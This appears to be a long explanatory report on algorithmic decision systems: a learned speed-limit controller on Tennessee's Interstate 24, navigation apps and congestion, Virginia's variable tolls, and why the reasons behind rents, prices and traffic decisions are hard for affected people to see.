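An earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives a different formula for the last guard. Under that formula, the middle sign takes the lower of its neighbours' limits, so the 60 would become 30. The rule may have changed between releases, or one formula may contain a mistake. To explain a particular limit, an outsider would need to know which version was running.

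The state's control centre required speed matching partly so that the limits could be "easily explained to motorists". Both papers acknowledge that this requirement rules out some designs for breaking up stop-and-go waves. One such design might slow free-flowing traffic well before a jam, so that fewer cars reach the jam before it clears. Tennessee gave up some possible improvement in traffic flow to make the limits easier for drivers to understand.

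Drivers don't always obey explainable limits, though, even when police can enforce them. Gu and Han found that compliance was lowest in the fast lane and highest in the slow lane, and lower among morning commuters heading into Nashville than among those driving home. They recommend more enforcement during congestion because they expect the system to become less effective if drivers get used to ignoring it.

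### The 98 percent figure

Zhang and colleagues report that the learned policy controlled the signs up to 98 percent of the time without a guard overriding it. That figure excludes six signs in each direction that have lower maximum speed limits. The table shows the share of decisions that no guard changed over the first six months.

| | All signs | Without the lower-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
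| Westbound, rush hour | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, rush hour | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Leaving those signs out is defensible. The policy treats every stretch as a 70 mph road, so on a 55 mph stretch the guard has to correct it whenever traffic is light. These routine corrections don't suggest that the policy handles traffic badly. But the all-day figures also include many quiet hours in which the policy only has to choose 70. In the eastbound rush hour, guards changed more than one decision in eight even at ordinary signs.

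The mask doesn't count as a guard in these figures, so a decision still counts as the policy's own when the mask removed the policy's first choice. Even 98 percent would therefore not mean that the policy could safely run without restrictions.

A better test is whether the signs warned drivers in time. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a sign showed 30 mph when a passing car would slow to below 30 before the next sign. The learned policy gave this warning 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 74.4 percent for the older rule-based program, which ran in the background on the same data. About 1.6 percent of the learned policy's 30 mph warnings were false, roughly the same as for the older program. The test covered a four-mile stretch on 15 weekday mornings.

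The researchers measured traffic for this test with a dense network of roadside cameras that the policy did not use. When they scored the policy with the coarser radar data that it did use, its success rate rose to 98.0 percent. The radar averages smooth over brief slowdowns, so the policy cannot detect them, and an auditor who relied on the same data would also miss them and overrate the system.

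The learned policy also reacted to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, while the older program took a little over two. The control centre's incident reports came more than nine minutes after the congestion began. Some staff there now treat an unusual drop in the speed limits as a sign to check the nearby cameras.

### Crashes before and after

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, preliminary data show that the speed-limit system reduced the crash rate by 26 percent. The underlying figures are less clear. They compare the year before the signs went live with the year after, in crashes per month:

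| Signs at the time of the crash | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Showing the usual limit | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

Zhang and colleagues ran sensor data from the year before through the algorithm to estimate when the signs would have shown a reduced limit. The 26 percent appears to be the sum of the 14 percent fall and the 12 percent rise, which treats the rise as an estimate of what would have happened without the signs. If that estimate is fair, the reduction is about 24 percent, because the correct calculation divides the two changes instead of adding them. But crashes in free-flowing traffic and crashes in queues often have different causes, so their trends may differ. Total crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6 percent.

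We also can't tell from these figures whether learning made the road safer. The rule-based program ran for most of the year after the launch, and the learned policy ran for a little over three months. Zhang and colleagues pooled the two periods to get a larger sample and call the results preliminary.

Gu and Han, of the University of Tennessee, provide a more independent estimate, although the state's transportation department paid for their study too. They used other highways around Nashville to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the new signs. Rear-end crashes were 14 percent below the prediction, crashes with suspected minor injuries 10 percent below, and crashes with only property damage 4 percent below. Secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell by 18 percent according to the counts in their table, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported a 50 percent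 fall after one year.

The fall in rear-end crashes is plausible, since the signs should prevent this type of crash. The estimates for serious injuries are less reliable. Gu and Han report an 18 percent reduction, but their table lists 34 crashes with suspected serious injuries against a prediction of about 29, which would be an increase. The reported percentage fits a count of 24 crashes, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

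Their crash totals also conflict. The counts by severity add up to 2,750 crashes before the signs and 2,330 after, but the table on secondary crashes shows a rise from 2,970 to 3,046. The two tables may draw on different records, and Gu and Han warn that nobody has fully reconciled the state's crash databases.

### Longer delays and disputed benefits

The extra safety may have meant longer trips for drivers. Rush-hour delay per mile rose by 9.8 percent eastbound and 41.4 percent westbound after the signs began operating, and congestion began earlier and lasted longer. Gu and Han think the longer congestion probably comes from the system's cautious settings.

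Growing traffic is another likely cause, especially westbound. Average rush-hour trips into Nashville had already lengthened from 26.1 to 29.7 minutes in the year before the signs. They reached 32.5 minutes in the signs' first year and fell to 31.4 in the second. Eastbound, however, delay increased even on several stretches where traffic had fallen. The study tries to separate the signs' effect on crashes from other causes, but does not do the same for delay.

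The disagreement about delay also affects estimates of whether the project was worth its cost. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) summarises the state's evaluation, which found benefits worth 4.98 times the cost, partly from less delay. Gu and Han calculated a ratio of 1.13. They counted only the savings from fewer crashes, because they found that delay had increased, and they assumed a shorter project lifespan and a higher discount rate.

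Even the ratio of 1.13 depends on the disputed count of serious injuries. If the count of 34 is correct, the same method gives a ratio of about 0.75, meaning the project would cost more than it saves in crash costs. Neither ratio accounts for drivers' extra travel time.

### Releases, open code and current status

Before a new version can control the signs, the developers run it for about a month on live traffic data without posting its speed limits, and watch how it behaves. The state then connects the new version to its traffic management software and checks it against a list of required responses. A version goes into service only if it passes, and a copy runs alongside it so engineers can find faults quickly. By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through this process.

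Zhang and colleagues have also published the code of the learned controller and a recording of its inputs and outputs during a typical morning rush hour. Anyone with the technical skill can rerun that hour and follow each limit through the policy, the mask and the guards. A tenant could learn far less about a recommended rent. But the rerun doesn't explain why the policy chooses one limit over another, because that choice depends on numbers it learned in training. The developers suggest that a simpler copy of the policy might help people understand its logic.

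Public code for one recorded hour also does not give outsiders access to the records of daily operation. Gu and Han report that outside consultants and contractors manage much of the corridor's operational data, which made it difficult for impartial evaluators to obtain. They recommend that the state create a central system for sharing the data.

The state was still expanding the system in 2026. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* describes the highway as under active management, while the project team works to launch a system for managing nearby main roads. That system could link the highway with ordinary traffic signals, since the decision software can already recommend signal timings as well as speed limits. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support*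 (2026) advises other agencies to check that their sensors work reliably before they start building such models.

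## How do navigation apps and variable tolls change which roads people take?

Signals and speed limits affect how quickly drivers get down a road, while navigation apps and tolls also affect which road they take. If each driver picks the fastest road available, all of them can end up with longer trips than necessary. The standard example, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, has only two roads.

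### Pigou's two roads

Suppose everyone in a town drives to the same workplace. Road A always takes 60 minutes. Road B is narrow and fills up, so it takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. If $x$ is the share on B, the average trip in minutes is

$$60(1-x)+60x^2$$

B is faster than A unless every driver takes B, so each driver picks B and the average trip takes 60 minutes. If the drivers split evenly, those on A would still need 60 minutes, but those on B would need only 30. The average would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible, and nobody would be worse off. But the even split won't last, because any driver on A can save almost 30 minutes by moving to B.

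A driver who moves to B slows down everyone already there. With 1,000 drivers split evenly between A and B, one more car on B adds 0.06 minutes to each of 500 trips, or 30 minutes in total. Drivers have no reason to consider this delay because it falls on other people. A toll on B worth 30 minutes gives them a reason. Driving on B then takes 30 minutes plus a toll worth another 30, which matches the 60 minutes on A, so the even split holds.

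If everyone values an hour at $20, the toll is $10. Drivers are not yet better off, because a trip on either road, counting the toll, is still equivalent to 60 minutes of travel. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, which averages $5 per driver, so whether drivers benefit depends on how the operator uses the money. Real drivers value their time differently. Someone who values an hour at $40 would pay up to $20 to save half an hour, while someone who values it at $10 would pay only $5. The toll therefore moves the second driver to the slow road, and this is more likely to happen to people with low incomes.

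### Serving one driver or the whole network

An app that serves its user will recommend B even when the drivers are evenly split. An app that serves the network would have to send half of them to A, and each of those drivers could save half an hour by ignoring the advice or switching apps. Drivers could take turns on the slow road and average 45 minutes over time, but each would still be tempted to skip their turn.

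*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2018) compares total travel time when drivers choose their own routes with the lowest total that central control could achieve. The price of anarchy is the first total divided by the second. In Pigou's example it is 60/45, or 1.33. The researchers suggest that navigation apps could recommend the routes that are best for drivers as a whole, or that connected automated cars could take those routes regardless of what their passengers would have chosen.

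Each seller's temptation to undercut protects buyers in the two-seller market described earlier, but a similar temptation on Pigou's roads hurts the drivers who give in to it.

An app can still shorten the average trip while few people use it. Suppose 80 percent of drivers used to take A out of habit, the average trip took 50.4 minutes, and the app sends all its users to B. When 37.5 percent of drivers have the app, half of all drivers are on B and the average trip takes 45 minutes. After that, each additional user lengthens the average trip, which is back to 50.4 minutes when 75 percent of drivers have the app and reaches 60 when everyone does. A study of an app's early users could therefore find real benefits that later disappear.

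### Four navigation services in three Italian cities

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, looked for this pattern in simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. They estimated morning-peak trips from private cars' GPS records, then requested routes for those trips from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. TomTom supplied three of the six routing options, including an "eco" option that takes fuel use into account.

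In each simulation, a share of the cars followed one of these options. The researchers raised this share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten percentage points and ran each step ten times, varying which cars followed the option. The remaining cars took an imperfect version of the fastest route, to imitate drivers who only roughly know the streets. A traffic simulator then simulated each car's trip, including queues and traffic lights, and estimated its carbon dioxide emissions.

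The table shows the results in heavy traffic. Main roads here are highways and major city roads, about 6 percent of the network.

| | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in the number of road segments used, at full adoption | 12–14% | 4–7% | 10–14% |
| Share of emissions on main roads, from no adoption to full adoption | 18% to 36% | 10% to 26% | 26% to 34% |
| Emissions per car as adoption rises | Lowest at 70–80% adoption | Keep falling for four options, by 19–22% at full adoption | End up higher than with no app for four options, by 0.5–9% |

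Rome came closest to Pigou's example. Emissions there were lowest when 20 to 70 percent of drivers used an app, depending on the option, but were still only about 3 percent lower on average than when no one used an app. In Milan, Google Maps and all three TomTom options kept reducing emissions up to full adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues think the cities differed because the apps tended to send drivers onto roads that were already busy in Rome but had carried little traffic in Milan.

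In light traffic, the apps mostly reduced emissions, by up to 11 percent in Milan. Rome was again an exception. Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom's fastest route raised emissions there by 1 to 2.4 percent at full adoption.

To see why the benefits fade, the researchers also simulated a grid of identical streets. When all the cars had the same origin and destination, emissions kept falling as more of them took the fastest route, even though they used fewer streets. When a second stream of cars crossed the first, emissions levelled off. Crowding onto fewer streets therefore seems to do harm mainly where streams of traffic get in each other's way.

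TomTom's eco option followed the same trend as the others, because a route that saves fuel for one car may not save fuel when thousands take it. Competition between apps did not help much either. Routes from different services overlapped by 76 percent on average, and simulations with drivers using a mix of services gave similar results. Like the separate pricing programs in earlier sections, the services can produce a common pattern without communicating.

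These results depend on how the simulated drivers behave without an app. Before each of them planned a route, the software multiplied the expected travel time on every road by a random number between 1 and 5. This can send a car on odd detours, while a real driver who doesn't know the area may stay on the main road. The shift to main roads could therefore be partly due to these detours, although the researchers got consistent results when they changed the upper limit to 3 or 7.

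They also requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic rather than live reports. This left out diversions around accidents and sudden jams, which many residents complain about.

Cornacchia and colleagues cite a more favourable result from another simulation, in which Google found that its routes in Salt Lake City cut travel time by 6.5 percent and emissions by 1.7 percent. An experiment on real roads would be difficult, because a company can direct only its own users and nobody can repeat the same morning's traffic without the app. The evidence that apps raise or lower city-wide emissions therefore still comes mainly from models.

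### Models of overloaded side roads and swinging traffic

Other researchers have modelled live diversions, usually with only a few roads. Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017), in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, simulated Interstate 210 near Los Angeles and two parallel city roads. When no drivers used apps, most stayed on the freeway even though the city roads were faster. As the share of drivers using apps rose to about 17 percent, traffic moved to the city roads until all three routes took the same time.

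Freeway drivers gain from this shift, but people who live on the other two roads get more traffic. The city roads also have traffic lights and stop signs, and nobody designed them to carry a freeway's overflow. This shift doesn't necessarily conflict with the Italian results, since Cornacchia and colleagues count major city roads as main roads.

Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, added a limit on how many cars can enter each road. Suppose 3,000 cars an hour arrive where a short road and a long road split. The short road can take 1,000 cars an hour and the long road 2,500, so there is room for everyone. But if 40 percent of drivers use an app and the short road is faster even when full, the app sends 1,200 cars an hour to the short road, 200 more than it can take. Those 200 join a queue every hour, while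 the other 1,800 cars take the long road, which has room for 700 more. In the model, the queue forms before the roads split, so an app that compares only the times on the two roads will not detect it.

Toso and colleagues found that this effect is most likely when many drivers use apps and follow them closely. They confirmed it in a more detailed traffic simulator, so it is less likely to result only from their equations. They also describe earlier research in which telling drivers about more routes lengthened trips overall.

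Live advice can also make traffic swing between routes. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020), drivers on a simple network get a new recommendation at every junction. If one of two parallel highways slows down, the app sends cars to the other. By the time enough of them have arrived to slow the second highway, the first has cleared, and the app sends the next cars back. In theory, traffic following this advice could settle into a pattern that gets the most cars through the network, but Bianchin and Pasqualetti show that after a disturbance it may keep swinging between the two highways and never settle.

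The paper proposes limiting how quickly drivers react, for example by having apps update their advice less often. Traffic would be steadier overall, but some drivers would stay in a jam they could have avoided. The paper also uses highway sensor data to illustrate the swings. These data can show congestion rising and falling, but not whether the drivers were following an app.

### Leonia closes its side streets

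Leonia, New Jersey, is about two and a half miles from the George Washington Bridge into New York. Commuters had long cut through the town, but in the late 2010s officials blamed navigation apps for sending many more, first along the main road and then down residential streets. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare* (2018) quotes a resident who sometimes needed 10 or 15 minutes to back out of her driveway.

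In January 2018 Leonia closed 60 side streets during rush hours to everyone except residents and people with a destination in town. Residents got yellow tags for their cars, and drivers who broke the rule risked a $200 fine. Mayor Judah Zeigler said the law was also aimed at navigation apps. The town had been talking to Waze and Google Maps, he said, and could only get its streets out of their recommendations by restricting access to those streets.

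A year earlier, Los Altos Hills in California had asked Waze to remove three roads from its map, according to *Cities Seeking New Weapons in the Battle Against Waze-Induced Traffic* (Brasuell, 2017). Waze does not grant requests of this kind, but it complied once the town had put up "No Thru Traffic" signs. This is another example of how a town can influence an app's routes through its own traffic rules, if it has the power to make them.

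Waze, which Google owns, welcomed Leonia's restrictions and said that the problem of spreading congestion across public roads "existed long before GPS apps". Leonia's history partly supports this, since the town was still relying on a 1998 traffic study when it defended its restrictions in court.

By May 2018, traffic had reportedly returned to the main roads, although the police had not fined anyone. If so, the signs and the changed app maps were enough to move drivers. But Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer and one of the commuters who sued Leonia, said the closures were pushing cars into neighbouring towns. Nearby Weehawken had already followed with its own restrictions. When one town closes its streets, it can give the next more reason to do the same, much as each driver who takes a shortcut ignores the delay to everyone else.

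On 30 August 2018 a court declared Leonia's street closures void. Bariso (2018) explains in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* that the closures affected traffic on a state road, so the town needed the state's approval, which it had not requested. CBS News reported that the judge also told Leonia to take down its signs and notify Waze and other apps, which were still showing the streets as off-limits.

Leonia passed new versions, but the state transportation commissioner rejected them in October 2020, partly because of the state's traffic counts. The counts showed that Leonia's rush-hour traffic was "not attributable to cut-through traffic" leaving the highways for the bridge, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). The commissioner also found that the restrictions would create more traffic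 problems and hazards, and the court upheld her decision.

This contradicts the usual account of Leonia as a town that an app overwhelmed. It doesn't fully settle the matter, because the court only checked whether the commissioner's decision was reasonable and did not reweigh the traffic evidence. Its short opinion also omits when and where the state counted cars. But the town's evidence is weak too. Zeigler said that about 4,000 cars normally entered Leonia during the morning and evening rush hours, and 12,000 when there was a tie-up at the bridge. A tie-up would send some extra drivers through the town even without apps. Measuring the apps' effect would require knowing which cars came off the highway and what routes the apps had given their drivers, and the app companies hold much of that data.

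### Complaints in France

Similar complaints have continued in France. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*, the mayor of Trémuson, a town of fewer than 2,200 people, says that apps send cars and heavy lorries through its centre whenever the nearby expressway slows down. He says he has also seen an app suggest the detour when the expressway was barely congested. His office contacted some of the companies without success. Apple, Google and Waze did not comment for the article.

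Some bad routes come from mistakes in the map. In Rungis, near Paris, traffic jammed a junction every morning, and a volunteer who edits Waze's map found that the map's street categories did not account for a new bypass. Six months after the town and Waze's volunteers began working together, some residents and shopkeepers saw an improvement and others saw none.

Towns can also make a shortcut slower. Many French towns have cut the speed limit on some streets from 50 to 30 km/h, and Waze should recommend those streets less once its users' recorded speeds drop. Under a decree of August 2022, French authorities can use a national database to flag roads that are unsuitable for diverted traffic, and app companies can consult it. A small town would then not have to negotiate with each company, but the database will reduce traffic only if the apps use the information.

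### Tolls on Interstate 66

A toll can influence drivers whichever app they use. Since 2017, Virginia has charged rush-hour tolls on Interstate 66 inside the Beltway, the ring road around Washington. The state had previously reserved this stretch for carpools at peak times, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Drivers without enough passengers can now pay to use it.

The toll rises and falls with congestion. Planetizen's *As Tolls Increase, Vehicle Trips Decrease on Dynamically Priced Express Lanes* (2020) reports that it changed every six minutes, with no upper limit, to keep traffic moving at 45 mph or more, the federal minimum for such lanes. The Commonwealth Transportation Board, which authorised the tolls in 2015, allowed whatever rates were necessary to comply with federal law.

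The state has not needed to work out what drivers' time is worth, as it would for Pigou's toll, because the system can find a price by trial and correction. Suppose the target is 3,000 cars an hour, and the toll rises by $1 for every 100 cars above it. If the toll is $10 and the system estimates 3,300 cars, the next toll is $13. Some drivers then leave earlier, share a car, take a bus or choose another road, and the toll falls again once traffic drops below the target. (These numbers and this rule are invented, and the real algorithm is more complex.)

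The two tolls also have different aims. Pigou's is meant to minimise the average trip time across both roads, whereas Virginia's is meant to maintain the speed of traffic on I-66. If the drivers who decline to pay crowd onto other roads, Virginia's toll can meet its target while trips in the area take longer on average.

Virginia adjusted the algorithm within months of starting the tolls. WTOP's *Va. tweaking I-66 toll pricing algorithm* (2018) reported plans to lower the target speed at times when a sudden backup was less likely. This suggests that the algorithm's target had been above 45 mph to leave a safety margin. In July the state also changed how the system calculates the amount of traffic. In WTOP's *Virginia lowers tolls for solo drivers on Interstate 66* (2018), the official in charge of tolling said that the same traffic would have cost drivers more two months earlier. In the invented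 example, a new method that counted the 3,300 cars as 3,150 would lower the next toll from $13 to $11.50, and a driver could easily conclude that the road was emptier.

Planetizen's *Capitalism at Work on an Interstate Highway* (2018) reported that soon after a toll began, speeds between 7:30 and 9:15 in the morning were lower than a year earlier. The toll had opened a carpool road to people driving alone, which makes the slowdown less surprising. Virginia's transportation secretary still opposed fixed limits on the price: "If we mandate certain limits, we can't adjust it." Once a toll reaches a cap, it can't rise further to discourage more drivers from entering, so the road may slow down. Without a cap, drivers had paid more than $40 at the busiest times.

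It is unclear whether the public can obtain the formula. In February 2016 a committee of the lower house proposed a version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1* (2016) that would have made the toll algorithm subject to the state's Freedom of Information Act. To check a toll, a driver would need both the formula and the traffic estimates for the right six minutes.

### What drivers know when they enter

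Drivers on I-66 learn the price before they commit to it. In WTOP's *How much is it?* (2017), published shortly before the tolls began, an official explained that each entrance has at least two signs. The first shows an advance price, and the second confirms what the driver will pay. Because space is limited, the signs show prices for only the shortest trip, the longest trip and one in between, so drivers making other trips have to estimate their toll.

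Toll rules differ between nearby roads. When toll lanes opened on I-66 outside the Beltway in 2022, the target speed was 55 mph and the price could change every 30 minutes, according to *Meet Virginia’s Newest Variable Toll Lanes* (Ionescu, 2022). On Interstates 495, 95 and 395, drivers pay the price shown on the last sign before the entrance. But Express Lanes' *Terms and conditions* warn that drivers on I-95 may pass further signs during the trip and have to either pay an additional toll or leave the lanes.

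Virginia's legislature had its audit commission, JLARC, review how well people understand all this. For JLARC's *Northern Virginia Tolling & Congestion; P3 Lessons Learned* (2024), staff surveyed people who had recently driven on the region's toll roads:

| Question | Share of drivers |
|---|---|
| Understood the idea of a price that changes with congestion | 85% |
| Read the price correctly from a still picture of a sign | 83% |
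| Read the price correctly from a video of approaching a sign at speed | 56% |
| Knew whether passing the sign locks in the price | 55% |
| Knew all the requirements for travelling free as a carpool | 44% |

The survey had 5,331 respondents but a response rate of only 11 percent, and people who answer questions about tolls may understand them better than most. Even so, the drop from 83 to 56 percent is large. A sign can give correct information that many drivers can't take in while moving, so an auditor who checked only the sign's accuracy would miss the problem.

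JLARC's survey did not test what drivers conclude from a high toll. One driver might take a $20 toll as a sign that the tolled lanes are jammed and avoid them, while another might think the free lanes are jammed and pay. Drivers can't tell from the toll alone how many minutes they will save, and $20 is a much better deal for 40 minutes than for five.

Researchers also can't easily tell how drivers interpret the price by comparing tolls with traffic. According to a 2020 Planetizen headline, trips fall as tolls rise, as one would expect if drivers treat the toll as a cost. But heavy traffic also pushes the toll up, so the busiest periods may have the highest prices even if every driver dislikes paying them. Researchers would need toll changes unrelated to traffic to separate the two effects. The July 2018 change to the algorithm might provide one.

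Signs that compare travel times would remove much of the ambiguity. When JLARC showed drivers an example with time estimates, 88 percent said the estimates would be useful. The federal manual on traffic signs suggests displaying comparative times but does not require it.

JLARC concluded that tolling in the region is generally understandable, but that differences between two private operators' signs may confuse drivers. It recommended that Virginia require consistent signs in future contracts. The state can't easily impose them on existing roads, because changing the terms might require it to compensate the operators.

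Contracts can also limit what the state does for drivers who don't pay. Under a 2012 agreement for the I-95 express lanes, Virginia must compensate the private operator if it adds free lanes to I-95, because they would draw paying customers away. JLARC found that the compensation could be substantial. The state might not add a lane even without this requirement, since its transportation department estimates that one would cost $12 billion and that congestion would probably return to current levels by 2040.

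## Why can affected people not see the reasons?

A tenant who asks why the rent rose and a driver who asks why the light is red may both get no answer, but for different reasons that call for different remedies. *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of models that learn from data. Pricing and traffic systems add three more. The pattern may arise from the interaction between programs, people never see the price or wait they would otherwise have had, and each person's loss is usually too small to be worth investigating.

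### Secrecy, skill and complexity

RealPage does not publish its formula, and only Amazon's internal records can show what Project Nessie did. A court can overcome such secrecy by ordering a company to hand over documents. Companies have some good reasons to keep secrets. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) lists trade secrets, private data and the risk of gaming, as when tax cheats learn which entries trigger an audit. But the risk of gaming is no reason to hide the rule behind the signals in Albuquerque and Portland that hold speeding drivers at a red light, because drivers can avoid the red light only by keeping to the speed limit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* warns that the AI industry has a large influence on how people argue about gaming and secrecy, and calls for direct disclosure duties on companies that sell AI to governments.

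Disclosure does little for people who can't understand what is disclosed. The developers of the Interstate 24 speed limits published their code, but most commuters would need an expert to use it to recalculate a morning's limits. Kroll and colleagues suggest that courts could likewise appoint technical experts to examine software on the court's behalf.

Complexity is an obstacle even for experts. Kroll and colleagues point out that a learning system's source code contains the method of learning, not the rule that the system learned. For a Q-learning program, the rule is in the 3,375 estimates. An expert who had them could list the program's preferred price in each of its 225 states, but no one can make such a list for a language model. Knowing the type of program doesn't help much either. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) shows that implementation details within one class of learning algorithm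 can determine whether the outcome looks collusive or competitive. And if a program keeps learning, its rule may have changed before anyone finishes analysing it.

Testing what a program does is a better remedy here than reading its code. An operator can also add limits that apply regardless of what the program has learned, such as the mask on the Interstate 24 signs. Kroll and colleagues add that deploying a system nobody can interpret is a design choice, so complexity does not excuse an operator who had a simpler option.

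### Rules that anyone can read

Many online sellers use repricing tools so simple that none of these three obstacles applies. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) studied such a tool experimentally in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*. Pairs of participants played sellers on a marketplace that shows buyers only the cheaper offer, in a slot called the Buy Box. They had no costs and could charge any whole number from 2 to 10. Each participant gave their program a starting price, a rule for when it held the Buy Box and a rule for when it had lost the Buy Box, and could not change these choices for 50 periods. The two programs took turns repricing, and a random draw settled ties.

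If both sellers start at 10, keep their price when they hold the slot, and match the other's price when they have lost it, neither price changes and buyers pay 10 in all 50 periods. If each seller instead undercuts the other by one after losing the slot, stopping at the minimum, the price falls to 2 in about ten periods. When one seller matches and the other undercuts, the price usually still reaches 2, but more slowly. The matching rule fits in one sentence, but someone who read it would also need to read the other seller's rule to tell whether buyers would pay 10 or 2.

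The experiment also varied what the tool's dashboard offered. Some participants saw a warning about price wars, some could ask a chatbot for advice, and some could pick from ready-made rules. Most of these changes raised prices, mainly because sellers chose higher starting prices and more lenient rules. Average prices were highest when the dashboard supplied a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. A message on a screen that buyers never see can therefore partly explain a high price. An artificial market with two sellers can't show how much commercial dashboards raise prices, but Hillenbrand and colleagues copied these features from real dashboards.

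Somebody has to compare both sellers' rules to find such a pattern, and neither seller can do this. Reid and colleagues write that no single organisation's controls can reach failures of this kind among agents built on language models. Hammond and colleagues recommend new forms of documentation, such as "ecosystem graphs" that map how datasets, models and their uses depend on each other. The equivalent for pricing would be a record of which sellers use which software, like the census that Clark and Ershov want for German petrol stations.

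### The missing comparison and the small loss

In the earlier example of a city where one program recommends a quarter of the rents, the tenant pays $1,750 and never sees the $1,669 that the landlord would have charged alone. A pedestrian at a retimed signal doesn't see how long the wait would have been under the old plan. The operator may not know either, since a landlord who has used the software for ten years has no record of what the rents would have been without it. Ordering the operator to disclose its records can't solve this problem, so someone has to estimate the alternative, for example from similar buildings or by running the old signal plan in a simulator. Similarly, Kroll and colleagues argue that discrimination by a rule is visible only across many people's cases, so people who examine just their own will miss it.

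Even a person who suspects a loss may have no reason to pursue it. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month comes to $300 a year for one tenant, far less than an expert's report would cost. For all tenants together, it comes to over a billion dollars a year. Likewise, when a signal's cycle goes from 90 to 120 seconds, the average pedestrian in the earlier example waits 14 seconds longer. Hardly anyone will complain to the city about so short a delay, but if 5,000 people cross there each day, together they lose more than 19 hours a day.

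People with small losses can pool their claims in a class action, or a public body can investigate on everyone's behalf. But that body must first decide that an investigation is worth its cost, and the evidence is thin for programs that learn to price on their own. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that researchers still dispute the size of the threat.

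### Who can see what

The table shows what each party can ordinarily see, without a lawsuit or a special agreement.

| System | Affected person | Operator | Regulator or other outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rent software | The rent on offer and advertised rents nearby | Landlord: its own leases and the recommendation. Supplier: all clients' leases and the formula | Advertised rents and some evidence of who uses the software |
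| Independent pricing programs | Posted prices | Its own program and sales, and rivals' posted prices | Posted prices, but often not which sellers use which program |
| Adaptive signals | The light and the queue in view | Detector data and timing across its network | Average delays and crashes; timing plans only if the operator shares them |
| Interstate 24 speed limits | The limit on the sign | Sensor data, every limit, and each correction by a guard | Published code and one recorded morning; other records are hard to get |
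| Navigation apps | Suggested routes and their estimated times | Its own users' trips and routes, but not those of other apps | Traffic counts, but not which drivers followed an app |
| Variable tolls | The price, but often not the minutes saved | Traffic estimates and the formula | Tolls and speeds; public access to the formula is unclear |

In four of the six systems, one operator or supplier holds most of the explanation, so a disclosure order could in principle produce it. For independent pricing programs and navigation apps, the explanation is split between companies that don't see each other's data, so a regulator would have to collect records from all of them.

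### Did people ever understand?

One objection is that people have never known these reasons. Few drivers understood the fixed plans of older traffic lights, and few travellers can explain an airline fare. The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the investor Vijay Pande, who says that human intelligence has always been "a black box". The paper argues that AI should not be held to a standard of transparency that nobody imposes on people, and that the remedy should fit the decision. For an important decision, that may mean an explanation if the algorithm is simple, or an analysis of its errors or proof that it followed its rules if it is complex.

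People don't need an explanation for every red light, but a resident could time a fixed signal with a stopwatch, find the same pattern the next day, and ask the engineer who wrote the plan to change it. Pittsburgh's Surtrac system revises its schedule every second, so one day's timings are a poor guide to the next day's.

Competition protected airline passengers who didn't understand a fare, as long as another airline had a reason to undercut it. The disputes over RealPage and German petrol stations are about whether that protection still works. If it doesn't, not knowing the reason for a price matters much more.

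Critics of transparency also say that people can judge outcomes without explanations. Assad and colleagues measured German petrol stations' margins without seeing any pricing code, and Gu and Han measured crashes in Tennessee without the timing plans of individual signals. Outcomes are the better evidence of whether a system harms people, because an accurate account of each program can still omit what the programs do together.

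Outcomes are much weaker evidence of who is responsible and what should change. Assad and colleagues could not tell whether neighbouring stations shared a software supplier. A regulator could investigate a shared supplier, but without one it would have to deal with many separate owners, each of whom may have done nothing unusual. Operators also hold much of the data needed to judge outcomes, so this approach requires some disclosure too.

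### When openness helps the sellers

Publishing a pricing rule could raise prices. In the two-seller market, a seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 earns about 0.07 more per round until the other seller responds. If the other seller has published a rule to match every cut within a minute, the first knows the gain won't last and may never cut its price.

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) warns that a firm may invite collusion by announcing which pricing model it has chosen, especially if the model is less accurate than the alternatives. A firm has little to gain from advertising a worse model unless it hopes its competitors will adopt it too. The warning comes from a theoretical model, and the paper acknowledges that firms have rarely made such announcements.

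Restricting information also has drawbacks. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) recommends that platforms give pricing programs averages over time instead of current prices, because collusion in its simulations was much more fragile when programs responded to a competitor's average price since their own last update. But it also acknowledges that a less transparent market is bad for consumers. Shoppers, for example, need current prices to find the cheapest seller.

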